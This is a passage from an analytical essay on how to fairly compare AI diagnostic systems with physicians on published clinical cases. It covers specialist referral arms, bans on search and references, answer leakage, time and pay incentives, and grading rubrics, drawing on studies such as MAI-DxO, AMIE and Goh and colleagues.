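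A referral is also different, because one doctor hands the case to another who knows the field and can examine the patient and order more tests. It also depends on choosing the right field. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of earlier research, describes a comparison in which specialists' diagnoses differed systematically. If doctors tend to diagnose diseases from their own field, a referral to the wrong specialist could make things worse, and a group of nine cardiologists might all make the same mistake.

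When real teams do better than individuals, it can be hard to tell whether they reasoned better or just had more information. *The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia* (Calabrese, Pezzuto and colleagues, 2021) covers 27 patients who died at a hospital in Padua. Non-pulmonologists had given all of them a main diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia. Lung specialists and radiologists reviewed the records, first separately and then together. Pathologists then joined them with the results from a small lung tissue sample. A full autopsy provided the correct diagnosis.

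| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Non-specialists | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| Pulmonologists | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Radiologists | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| Pulmonologists and radiologists | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Pathologists | 25 of 27 (93%) |
| All three specialties | 25 of 26 (96%) |

Most of the improvement in accuracy as more experts joined came with the pathologists. Discussion between the pulmonologists and the radiologists added very little to what either group had managed alone. The pathologists were right in 25 of 27 cases on their own, and the whole team did hardly any better. Only the pathologists had lung tissue to examine, and the autopsy that provided the correct answer was itself largely an examination of the lungs.

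The non-specialists' low score also has a lot to do with how Calabrese and colleagues chose and marked the cases. They included only patients whose doctors had blamed COVID-19 pneumonia. The autopsy found only that disease in 11 of the 27 cases, the same number the non-specialists got right. Most of the others had COVID-19 pneumonia along with something else, such as a bacterial infection or cancer. COVID-19 pneumonia was absent or a minor finding in only five cases. The non-specialists had also been treating patients during the first wave of the pandemic, while the specialists had time to review the complete records afterward.

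A written CPC already includes much of what a hospital team contributes, such as the radiologists' descriptions of the scans. A radiologist added to the physician arm would have little to do with only text to read, and neither would a pathologist without slides. To compare AI with a real hospital team, researchers would have to give the team the original images and tissue, and preferably give the AI the same material.

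### How to build a matched-specialist arm

Giving each case to one suitable specialist would be simpler than assembling a team, but researchers would have to decide who is suitable. The obvious method, choosing someone from the field of the final diagnosis, would give away at least part of the answer.

A case of Erdheim-Chester disease shows how much a specialist might learn just from being assigned it. Yu and colleagues count it as a blood disease, so a researcher who assigned cases by diagnosis could send this one to a hematologist. But the patient came to the hospital with breathlessness and swelling, and a generalist might well have sent her to a cardiologist. A hematologist who received her case in a study would wonder why and start thinking about blood diseases that affect the heart. The organizers of a CPC can give a discussant the same kind of hint when they choose whom to invite.

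Human Dx, a large database, labels its cases by specialty using both the correct diagnosis and the diagnoses that users suggest. This is fine for sorting cases on a website, but a researcher who used the labels to assign cases to specialists would be relying partly on the correct diagnosis.

A fairer method would be to have generalists make the referrals. Three of them could read the opening of each case, without knowing the diagnosis, and name the specialist they would call. The researchers would then follow the majority. One of Microsoft's cases opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, low blood oxygen and shadows on his lungs. The generalists would probably choose a pulmonologist or an infectious disease specialist, and either would be a reasonable choice whatever the illness turned out to be.

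Generalists would sometimes choose the wrong specialist. They might have sent the woman with lead poisoning to a gastroenterologist for her abdominal pain or a psychiatrist for her suicidal thoughts, and few would have thought of a toxicologist. Researchers should keep these cases in the results, because real patients also get sent to the wrong clinic. They could also let the specialist refer the case once more, as a specialist would in practice, and count the final answer.

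Specialists shouldn't be able to learn much about a diagnosis from being assigned the case. A rheumatologist who receives only rheumatology cases will soon notice. The researchers could mix in some cases from other fields and tell her they have done so. Her answers to those cases would also show how well she does outside her specialty, which would help separate the effect of matching specialists to cases in their field from the possibility that the specialists in the study were better doctors overall.

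Generalists should work on the same cases as the specialists, under the same rules. Without them, a high score for the specialists could mean only that the cases were easier than those in earlier studies. Each case should also go to more than one specialist, to avoid a weakness of the PULSE study, which used one person's performance to represent a whole level of expertise.

This would take a reasonable amount of doctors' time. If three specialists worked on each of Microsoft's 56 test cases and took as long per case as the generalists did, they would need about 33 hours altogether, compared with the generalists' total of about 150. Recruiting would be harder, because the study would need several doctors from each of perhaps a dozen fields, and some doctors might get only two or three matched cases.

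Google had already done much of that recruiting for the AMIE study. If the researchers had assigned the cases to their specialist graders by presentation and asked for the graders' own lists before showing them the answer, they would have had a matched-specialist arm.

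## References and search: what a ban measures

Researchers must decide what the physicians in a study may look up. Doctors routinely consult references at work, but a well-chosen search can find the diagnosis of a published case online. If the physicians can search freely, their scores may partly reflect how well they can find the published answer.

Microsoft's researchers barred physicians from consulting outside sources to keep them from finding the published answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* also mentions the AI-generated summaries that some search engines now show. A physician who meant only to search Google could be shown a language model's diagnosis.

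The ban protects the test, but it also changes what the score means. A doctor who has never heard of Erdheim-Chester disease can't diagnose it from memory, however well she reasons. With a search engine, she could look up the thickened tissue around the kidneys and aorta, find the disease and check whether it fits. At work, she might spend an extra ten minutes doing this, but under a ban she gets the case wrong. Her score then depends on both how much medicine she remembers and how well she reasons, and nobody can separate the two afterward.

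In both the AMIE and Microsoft studies, physicians scored higher when they could look things up, although the AI kept a lead.

Researchers sometimes ban references to isolate a model's effect on physicians' diagnoses, rather than to prevent leaked answers. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases unaided, then again after seeing a model's suggestions. They were not allowed to look anything up between rounds. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't have told whether a changed diagnosis came from the model or the reading. The ban makes sense there, but it leaves open whether the model helps more than a search would.

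### Is a ban fair?

The usual defense of a ban is that the same rule applies to the physicians and the model. Microsoft's basic prompt let a model ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, but not search. The physicians couldn't search either, so they relied on what they already knew, and the model relied on its training.

The objection is that a ban on references and search disadvantages only the physicians. A language model's training text includes a great deal of medical writing, and the model can reproduce far more of it than any physician can remember. Physicians make up for their limited memory by looking things up, and the ban stops them from doing so.

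Banning references and search for both sides suits only a test of memory. If researchers want to know whether physicians or the model would do better at work, each side should keep what it would have in a clinic, except the answer to the case. The model would keep its memory, which is part of the product, and the physicians would keep UpToDate.

The equal rule also doesn't prevent answer leakage, where a physician or a model finds the published answer instead of working it out. NEJM keeps its cases behind a paywall, but Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that some models may have been trained on them. Physicians read the journal too, and one who remembers last year's article about the woman with lead poisoning can diagnose that case without searching.

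For models, the standard check for memorization is to compare accuracy on cases published before and after the training text ends. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 Case Records. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But those percentages work out to 109 older cases and only 34 newer ones, so the comparison could easily have missed a real drop of 10 or 15 points. Memorized cases may therefore have raised the score. Even 15 points would explain only a small part of the lead that o3, a later model, had over Microsoft's physicians.

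Some AI systems also search while they work. Dr. CaBot can make up to 25 literature searches per case. It also receives two past discussions as examples of style, and these could easily mention the right disease. No physician in the AMIE or MAI-DxO study had this kind of help.

Search helps models, at least in finding literature. Buckley and colleagues gave models a clinical claim from a Case Record and asked for the paper that supported it. With up to five searches, Dr. CaBot included the right paper among its ten suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 27% for o3 without search. It would be hard to justify comparing a system like this with physicians who can't look anything up.

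### What doctors could do with Google

The best-known test of search on Case Records is Tang and Ng's *Googling for a diagnosis* (2006), which used the 26 diagnostic cases that NEJM published in 2005. The two doctors, a trainee in respiratory and sleep medicine and a rheumatologist, read each case without the discussion or the answer, agreed on three to five search terms and typed them into Google. They preferred unusual combinations, such as "cardiac arrest sleep."

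They then went through the first three to five pages of results and picked up to three diagnoses that seemed to fit. The search counted as a success if one of them was right. They succeeded in 15 cases (58%, 95% confidence interval 38% to 77%).

Google returned the pages, but two doctors, Tang and Ng, chose the search terms and decided which diseases fitted the patient, so the score reflects their judgment too. They tried to keep their own knowledge from influencing the results. In one case, they had worked out that the patient had "hot tub lung," a reaction to bacteria in the water, but they counted the search as a failure because Google gave prominence only to the broader group of lung diseases. They admit, though, that the diagnosis was sometimes evident to them and could have affected their choice of terms.

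They also didn't write down their diagnoses before searching, so we can't tell how many of the 15 they would have got without it. The article doesn't mention removing pages about the NEJM cases themselves from the search results. The two specialists did fairly well with Google, at 58%, but we don't know how much of that was due to Google.

*Googling for a veterinary diagnosis* (Allen, Alpi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with 30 published cases of dogs and cats and filled the first of these gaps. Before anyone searched, a generalist with three years of experience and a specialist with 26 years listed three possible diagnoses each. Both had the right one in 10 cases (33%). They also wrote search terms, which somebody else entered into Google. The generalist then read the results from both sets of terms and chose diagnoses from them.

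The reported success rate with Google was 42% (22 of 52), which excludes eight attempts in which the generalist found nothing useful in the results. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 37% (22 of 60), barely better than the two vets did unaided. The improvement wasn't statistically significant on the published figures either. Google helped the generalist correct five diagnoses but led her to replace two right answers with wrong ones.

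The two vets also used search differently. The generalist typed in the animal's problems, averaging 12 words per search. The specialist mostly typed in the names of diseases they already suspected, averaging four words. The generalist found the right diagnosis in the specialist's results in 13 cases and in her own results in 9, though the difference could be due to chance. Search plausibly works better for someone who already has a good idea of what to look for. If so, letting generalists search won't make them diagnose as well as specialists.

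Both studies are small, and the veterinary one had a single vet at each level. They suggest that allowing free search instead of banning references makes less difference than critics of the ban might expect, at least for a doctor who doesn't know where to begin. Microsoft's later generalists gained a useful 14 points but remained far behind the AI.

### Ways to allow search and hide the answer

Researchers have several options between a complete ban and an open browser that let physicians look things up without finding the published case, but each has a drawback.

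The cleanest design uses unpublished cases. Physicians can then search anything, and a model can't have memorized the answers. But other researchers can't check the cases for fairness, and the cases are hard to keep secret. Each new study shows them to more doctors and usually sends the text to a company's model. The company could then use it in later training unless the account rules that out.

Unpublished records can also contain the answer. In the test on referral letters described earlier, Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 64% of cases, but in only 31% of a subset of 26 whose letters didn't mention the diagnosis. Those cases may have been harder. But referring doctors often write down what they suspect, and a system that repeats a correct suspicion gets credit for the diagnosis.

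Researchers could instead get cases from a journal before publication. NEJM must have done something like this when it printed Dr. CaBot's differential next to the discussant's. The physicians could then use the whole internet, because the answers wouldn't be online yet. But NEJM publishes only about 40 new Case Records a year, so it would take well over a year to collect as many as Microsoft's 56 test cases, and the physicians would have to finish each case before it was published.

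Recently published cases, like those in Microsoft's test set, are easier to get and may be too new for a model to have trained on, but a physician can still look them up.

A closed library would let physicians search a fixed collection of textbooks and articles that doesn't include the case. Mark Taubert, a palliative care doctor, proposed a looser version in *Use of Google as a diagnostic aid* (2006), a letter replying to Tang and Ng. He advised colleagues to add the name of a clinical knowledge base to their Google searches so that they wouldn't have to sift through personal pages and discussion forums.

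Dr. CaBot already has a closed library of about 1.6 million abstracts from 204 leading journals. Some NEJM cases were among them, so Buckley and colleagues removed the abstracts of the cases themselves. Researchers could give physicians the same collection, which would make the comparison unusually even. But physicians would have to use an unfamiliar tool, and abstracts leave out much of what a textbook explains. Abstracts might still be useful, since three of the six sources that led to a corrected diagnosis in the veterinary study were journal abstracts.

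Researchers could also block the journal's website, record what physicians search for, and otherwise let them use their normal tools. This is closest to practice, but blocking one site isn't enough for a memorable case. Live Science and the Advisory Board both reported on the athlete with the toothpick in his intestine. The researchers would also have to turn off AI summaries and stop physicians from using their phones. The log would at least show who had opened a page about the case, but the researchers would need to decide in advance what to do with those physicians' answers.

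Researchers can also ask physicians whether they recognize a case and exclude the ones they do. Asking takes little effort, but it can eliminate many cases. The veterinary specialist found 10 of the 30 cases familiar but was sure about only four. A specialist may also confuse having seen the disease with having read the article, so excluding every familiar case could remove the ones that specialist knows best. Researchers can't screen cases for the AI by asking it, because a model may have absorbed a case without being able to report it.

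None of these options is clearly best for every study. For Case Records, blocking sites and logging searches would probably be the most practical, since researchers could use the existing cases. For a smaller study, unpublished cases are better because nobody has to monitor the physicians' browsing.

### A trial with unpublished cases

The best example of an open-reference comparison uses a set of cases from the early 1990s. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases of real patients for *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994). The study tested four commercial programs on these cases, and the programs listed the correct diagnosis between 52% and 71% of the time. The cases stayed unpublished so that researchers could reuse them.

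Thirty years later, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave six of the cases to 50 US physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Four of the researchers had read through the set and selected cases with several plausible diagnoses, excluding exceedingly rare diseases. They also updated the laboratory results and replaced telltale terms with plain descriptions. "Livedo reticularis," for instance, became a purple, red, lacy rash. That change probably made searching harder, because typing the Latin term into Google would quickly turn up a short list of causes.

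The physicians were mostly in internal medicine, and just under half were still residents. All of them could use whatever they normally used at work, such as UpToDate or Google. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half access to GPT-4 as well and told the others not to use any language model. Everyone had one hour to do as many of the six cases as they could and was told to put quality first. They typically finished five, at about nine minutes each.

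For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which group an answer came from. The score is for reasoning, and the final diagnosis contributes only a small part of it, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that a physician solved 74% of the cases.

The median score was 74% for physicians with their usual resources and 76% for those who also had GPT-4. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, Goh and colleagues estimated the benefit of GPT-4 at 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 on its own, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%. It outscored the physicians who didn't have it by an estimated 16 points.

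The physicians in this study had their references, and GPT-4 couldn't have memorized the cases, yet it still did better. So reference bans and leaked answers can't fully explain the AI's lead in other studies. The evidence is limited, though, because GPT-4's score comes from three attempts at the same six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead runs from 2 to 30 points.

The trial also can't show how much the references helped, because no group worked without them. A third group barred from using references would have made it possible to measure this on cases where leakage wasn't a concern.

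The trial is better known for finding that GPT-4 barely helped the physicians who had it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 may have helped so little because the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but nobody tested these explanations.

### Later trials on the same cases

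Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same six cases to o1-preview, which had a median score of 97%, and compared its results with the existing scores from Goh's physicians. The estimated lead over physicians with their usual resources was 20 points, but it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and o1-preview wasn't clearly better than GPT-4 either. Improvements between models are hard to detect with only six cases and scores already near the maximum.

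The 2024 preprint of the same work, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The 2026 version in *Science* drops "superhuman" from the title but still says that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, which is too strong a claim for these six cases.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, looked for a better way to combine doctors and AI in a trial with 70 physicians, the same cases and the same one-hour limit. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that, unlike an ordinary chatbot, was instructed to give its own opinion, compare it with the doctor's and comment on where they disagreed. One group consulted it from the start. The other first answered with conventional resources, then pasted their answers into it and revised them.

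| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 82% (AI second), 85% (AI first) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% |

The physicians with usual resources scored almost the same in both trials, which makes the figure of about 75% fairly convincing for these six cases. With the redesigned tool, physicians came much closer to the AI's own score, and the remaining gap wasn't significant. (The abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, and the results section gives 87%.)

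Part of the improvement in the AI-second group may have come from seeing the case a second time, as in the AMIE study. A second look can't explain the 85% in the AI-first group. Everett and colleagues also noticed that when the AI received a doctor's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent opinion seemed to follow them. Such an opinion may repeat the doctor's mistake.

Results outside this set of cases are mixed. In a trial by many of the same researchers, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026). Students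 with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, while those without one did so 32.4% of the time. No student in the control group correctly diagnosed a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Students have more to learn from a model than experienced doctors, so this result is probably weak evidence about attending physicians.

### Should the physicians have AI too?

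In late 2023, 16% of the physicians in Goh's trial used a language model every week. About a year later, roughly 39% of those in Everett's trial described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. Both groups volunteered for studies of AI, mostly at teaching hospitals, so neither represents doctors in general. But many doctors' "normal resources" now include a chatbot, and the rest may see AI answers when they use a search engine. The control group in Everett's trial could use Google, so some of them may have seen AI summaries even though they were meant to work without AI.

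To test whether an AI system beats the care patients receive today, a study should let physicians use whatever AI they normally use. Otherwise, it compares the system with the practice of a few years ago. Access to AI could change the results a great deal. The physicians in Microsoft's 2025 study scored about 66 points below the best version of MAI-DxO. A physician who had o3 and always accepted its answer would have been about 7 points behind, but one who used o3 as Goh's physicians used GPT-4 might have gained very little.

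That example also shows why the comparison can't settle whether AI diagnoses better than a doctor. When physicians can use the model that researchers are testing, a physician who copies every answer will tie with it. One who scores lower has rejected some good suggestions, and one who scores higher has caught some of the model's errors. The comparison therefore tests whether a doctor improves the AI's answers or makes them worse, which a hospital would need to know before letting the AI work alone.

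Whether doctors should have the tool is a separate question, which requires comparing physicians who have AI with physicians who don't. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who provide much of the primary care there, to treat real patients with or without a language model. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within two weeks in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the others. There was no significant difference after adjustment, a result that a high score for the model alone would not have predicted.

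Researchers who want to say that AI outperforms doctors therefore still need a group of doctors who can use references but not AI, even if fewer doctors now work that way. It is the only group with open references whose score doesn't include a model's help. Researchers could also add a group that uses AI, as Goh and colleagues did, with little extra work. If the cases were unpublished, they wouldn't need to ban anything besides AI.

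## Time limits, effort and incentives

References help physicians only if they take the time to use them. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered 16 clinical questions from memory and then again with a tool for searching the medical literature. From memory, all the groups scored between 31% and 36%, about what guessing would produce. With the tool, scores rose by 10 percentage points, to 41%, under high time pressure and by 29 points, to 65%, under low time pressure.

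Some researchers set a time limit, as Goh and colleagues did by allowing an hour for up to six cases. Microsoft's researchers set no limit, and their physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case. A time limit therefore can't explain the physicians' low score, but they may still have stopped early because of workload, pay or boredom.

### Experiments on time and accuracy

In a doctoral thesis, Alqahtani describes two experiments with senior internal medicine residents in Riyadh. Each resident diagnosed eight short written cases on a computer. After every case, the program showed half of the residents a warning that they were behind schedule, whatever their actual pace. In the earlier experiment, the warning was only two colored bars. In the later one, Alqahtani added written messages to hurry and asked the residents to imagine a busy emergency room.

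In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave 20 cases to second-year residents in Canada. They told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes. A year later, they told 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective.

| | Time per case (faster group, slower group) | Accuracy (faster group, slower group) |
|---|---|---|
| Alqahtani, colored bars, four complex cases | 191 s, 205 s | 25%, 26% |
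| Alqahtani, bars and written messages, all eight cases | 96 s, 152 s | 33%, 51% |
| Norman and colleagues | 69 s, 89 s | 44.5%, 45.0% |

Accuracy in Alqahtani's experiments includes half credit for partly correct answers.

Only the written messages made a clear difference. Residents who saw them worked more than a third faster and made 37% more errors. The colored bars barely changed how fast residents worked, so that experiment is weak evidence about what happens when doctors hurry.

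Norman and colleagues found almost no benefit from telling residents to slow down. They tested the two groups in different years instead of assigning residents at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The residents told to slow down also spent only 20 seconds longer on each case, which may not have been enough to help.

Alqahtani explains the conflicting results by proposing that time matters most when a doctor is fairly inexperienced and the case is moderately difficult. Experienced doctors may need less time, and if a case is too hard, extra time won't supply the missing knowledge. In the later experiment, the effect of time pressure was not statistically significant on the four hardest cases or among the more experienced residents. But Alqahtani made these comparisons after seeing the results. The experiment had only 42 residents, and the p-value for the hardest cases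 was 0.08, so time pressure could easily have done some harm there too.

Studies of more experienced doctors give the explanation some support. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes a comparison of fast and slow work among 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors. According to Alqahtani, working faster did not significantly reduce accuracy in either group. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the way researchers framed the case affected emergency physicians' chances of identifying a particular diagnosis, but time pressure did not.

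Most of the cases in these experiments were easier than CPCs. The eight in Alqahtani's later experiment included appendicitis, viral hepatitis and hyperthyroidism, and residents who weren't under pressure scored 51%. The complex cases in the earlier experiment were closer to CPCs in difficulty, with scores of about 25%. Only one resident correctly diagnosed a case of septic shock from pneumonia combined with a ruptured aortic aneurysm. For comparison, unassisted experienced generalists in the AMIE and MAI-DxO studies ranked or named the right diagnosis first in 16% to 20% of Case Records.

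If Alqahtani is right, extra time would have helped those generalists relatively little, because they were experienced and the cases were very hard. This seems plausible for the AMIE physicians' first lists, since they had the whole presentation and no references. It is less convincing for the MAI-DxO study, because a physician who stops a stepwise case early never sees the findings she didn't ask for, whereas the residents in the time experiments saw every finding however fast they worked. With a few more minutes, she could have asked for the biopsy result and thought about it.

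### Why long sessions don't mean better answers

Doctors usually take longer on the cases they get wrong. In the study by Norman and colleagues, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones. Checking whether Microsoft's physicians did better on the cases where they spent longer would therefore be a poor test of whether more time helps.

That could happen simply because better doctors are faster. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, tested this by comparing each of 117 residents' correct diagnoses with the same resident's incorrect ones. The correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and the incorrect ones 129. The residents probably recognized some diseases quickly and struggled with the rest. So even if Microsoft's physicians spent longer on the cases they missed, this wouldn't mean that extra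 time was useless.

How doctors use the extra time also matters. In structured reflection, a doctor writes down the findings for and against a first diagnosis, then does the same for the alternatives. Alqahtani cites work by Mamede and colleagues in which more time improved diagnosis under some conditions, and a large study of a certification exam in which reconsidering answers helped most on complex cases. Reflection seems less reliable when doctors decide for themselves when to do it. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) studied this kind of reflection in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* and concluded that "taking a second look is not enough."

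The physicians in Goh's trial had to list findings for and against three diagnoses, so filling in the answer form required them to reflect. Microsoft's physicians only had to type a diagnosis, while MAI-DxO's panel had instructions to argue against its leading diagnosis before continuing. Researchers could ask physicians to do the same, which would show how much of the panel's benefit comes from a habit that doctors could adopt.

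Reflection has limits, though. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman (2024) argues that diagnostic errors come from not having access to the right knowledge, whether the doctor is thinking quickly or slowly. In an earlier review, Norman, Monteiro and colleagues found that teaching doctors to recognize their biases didn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganize their knowledge had small but consistent benefits. On this view, thinking for longer can't replace looking up an unfamiliar disease.

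### Pay, workload and motivation

How much effort physicians make in a study may depend partly on how researchers pay them. If the rate is $25 per case, a physician who spends 12 minutes on each case earns $125 an hour, and one who spends six minutes earns $250. Hourly pay removes this reason to hurry but rewards working slowly. A bonus for correct answers would encourage physicians to try harder, but when the cases are published, it would also give them a reason to look up the answers.

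McDuff and colleagues report that vendor companies paid the AMIE physicians market rates for their specialty, with no reward for accuracy. They don't specify whether the companies paid by the hour or by the case. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* doesn't mention pay in its description of the physician arm. Neither team compared different ways of paying, so we can't tell how much a bonus for accuracy would have raised the physicians' scores.

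Microsoft also asked its physicians to complete as many cases as possible. Alqahtani put residents under pressure with a very similar instruction ("Do your best to diagnose as many cases as possible") and false warnings that they were behind. Microsoft's physicians didn't see such warnings, so they probably felt much less hurried.

The workload was also heavy. At the average pace, Microsoft's physicians spent about seven hours each on their cases, and anyone who completed all 56 would have spent about 11. The AMIE physicians each had about 30 cases, and their second lists alone took between three and four hours. Neither paper reports how many cases a physician did in one sitting, though someone who does three cases an evening for two weeks may work quite differently from someone who does them all in a weekend.

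Microsoft's physicians also never found out whether their answers were right. This stopped them from learning how strictly the grader marked, but a physician who was missing four cases out of five also had no warning that she needed to change her approach. She might not have realized it on her own, since Staal and colleagues found almost no relationship between residents' average confidence and their accuracy.

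The physicians probably spent some of the 12 minutes typing requests and waiting for replies, which left them less time to think. Interruptions are probably a smaller concern. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions had no measurable effect, though the last included only 30 residents.

All these conditions could have lowered the physicians' scores, but none is likely to explain most of the AI's lead. In Goh's trial, physicians who could use references and were told to put quality first still scored well below GPT-4.

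### When physicians choose how many cases to do

Letting physicians choose their own workload can bias the average. Here is an invented example with two doctors:

| | Cases completed | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. A | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Dr. B | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All cases pooled | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Average of the two doctors | – | – | 25% |

The pooled score is much lower because Dr. A, who rushed, contributed five-sixths of the answers. If Dr. B had been the one to complete 50 cases, at the same accuracy, the pooled score would have been 35%, more than double the actual figure, even though neither doctor's ability would have changed.

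Microsoft's researchers report the average number of cases per physician but not each physician's total. In an appendix, they chart the results of every physician who completed at least 10 cases, which suggests some may have done fewer. They don't say whether they weighted cases or physicians equally when calculating the 19.9%.

The most accurate physician scored 41%, so no weighting of these physicians' scores could raise their average above that. Even if the average were 41%, MAI-DxO would still have been about twice as accurate as the physicians, though not "four times as accurate".

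Microsoft's researchers randomized the order of cases. Otherwise, if everyone had started with the same 10 easy cases, physicians who stopped early would have seemed better than those who continued. But random order doesn't stop fast workers from counting for more. The simplest solution is to assign everyone the same number of cases, as in the AMIE study, or at least to report both averages.

### What equal time would mean

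A model can give an answer before a physician finishes reading the first paragraph of a case. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, one model took about 5 seconds and cost $0.03 per case, while another took two minutes. The median time from these patients' first symptoms to the end of their evaluation was 7.6 years.

Giving both sides the same time limit would make little sense in most studies. A physician can do nothing useful in 5 seconds, and in 12 minutes the faster model could run about 140 times in a row, or many more times on several computers at once. How much a model can do in a fixed time therefore depends mostly on the hardware. An equal deadline is more reasonable for emergencies, where a good diagnosis helps little if it comes too late.

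Another rule would be to give both sides the same budget. Running the AI model for a MAI-DxO session costs about $0.15. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, 12 minutes costs $30, enough for about 200 sessions. The extra sessions would probably help the AI less than it seems, since Microsoft's ensemble of several panels was less than 4 percentage points more accurate than a single panel.

In a stepwise case, tests also cost far more than paying for a physician's time or running a model. Each extra run may order more tests, and Microsoft's researchers charged the ensemble for all of them. An equal-cost comparison should therefore include the cost of tests. The budgeted version of MAI-DxO nearly meets this standard, since it spent slightly less per case than the physicians. That comparison can help a hospital decide how to spend its money, but it doesn't show how well physicians could do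 if they took more care.

The remaining option is to let each side work until it is satisfied with its answer. Microsoft's study nearly did this. The physicians had no time limit, and MAI-DxO had instructions to commit to a diagnosis once its certainty passed a threshold. But a physician may stop because she is sure, because she has run out of ideas, or because she is tired or wants to get on to something else, and these last two reasons don't apply to MAI-DxO.

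This third rule seems best for testing whether AI diagnoses better than physicians, as long as the physicians have good reasons to keep working. Researchers could assign a fixed number of cases, spread them over several days and pay by the hour. Some physicians might work slowly to earn more, but that would raise the study's cost without making the comparison less fair.

### What researchers should record

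Researchers should report how they paid the physicians and how long each physician spent on each case, including any first attempt. McDuff and colleagues give the average time for the second lists of diagnoses but not for the first, unassisted ones. Averages can also hide wide variation. The physicians who used search spent an average of 7.2 minutes on their second lists, with a standard deviation of 5.3, so some of them probably gave up after a minute or two.

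After each diagnosis, physicians could also choose a reason for stopping, such as being confident, having no more ideas or wanting to move on. More time would probably not have helped much if most of the wrong answers came from physicians who had run out of ideas. But if most came from physicians who wanted to move on, the score would be a poor measure of what those physicians could do.

A confidence rating would help check those reasons. Staal and colleagues found that a given resident was about 12 points more confident when right than when wrong, although confidence was a poor guide to which residents were more accurate. When asked, residents said in 63% of cases that they would have liked to look something up. Microsoft's researchers could have asked the same question without relaxing their ban on references.

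Microsoft may already have the data to check for fatigue. Because each physician saw the cases in random order, the last ten should have been about as hard as the first ten. If physicians spent less time on the last ten and got fewer of them right, their 19.9% accuracy probably understates what they could have done with a lighter workload.

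## Grading, sampling and borrowed physician scores

Graders have to decide whether each physician's answer is right. Physicians can describe one disease in several ways, and a vague or partly wrong answer may pass under one grading rule and fail under another. Researchers then average the results over cases and physicians. Some recruit no physicians and take the human score from an earlier study.

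### Near misses

Specialists in the AMIE study graded each list of diagnoses as a whole, using a five-point scale that Bond and colleagues had developed to test older diagnostic software. Microsoft's rubric for MAI-DxO also has five points, but it rates a single final diagnosis.

| Mark | Bond scale | Microsoft's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The list includes the correct diagnosis | Same as the correct diagnosis, or more specific |
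| 4 | Something very close, but not an exact match | Right disease, with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | Right general category, but with a major error or an unrelated extra diagnosis |
| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help | Only superficial similarity |
| 1 | Nothing related | No meaningful overlap |

Microsoft counted a score of 4 or 5 as correct because a doctor acting on such an answer would give largely the same treatment as for the correct diagnosis. In the AMIE study, a list of diagnoses counted as correct only if it included the correct diagnosis itself, which is a 5 on the Bond scale.

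Suppose the confirmed diagnosis is infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*, an infection of the heart's inner lining, and a physician answers "bacterial endocarditis." *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* gives these as an example of two descriptions that lead to the same treatment. Because the answer leaves out the organism, it would probably score a 4 on Microsoft's scale, which counts as correct. A specialist using the Bond scale could also give it a 4, for a close but inexact match, but that score would count as a miss.

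If she had blamed a fungus instead, Microsoft's rubric would probably give her a 3 for getting the cause wrong. Writing "bacterial endocarditis and lupus" would also lower her score to 3 because the extra diagnosis is unrelated, whereas an extra entry on an AMIE list did not lower the score. Graders can disagree even about her original answer. An infectious disease specialist might score it lower, since doctors choose antibiotics partly by the organism.

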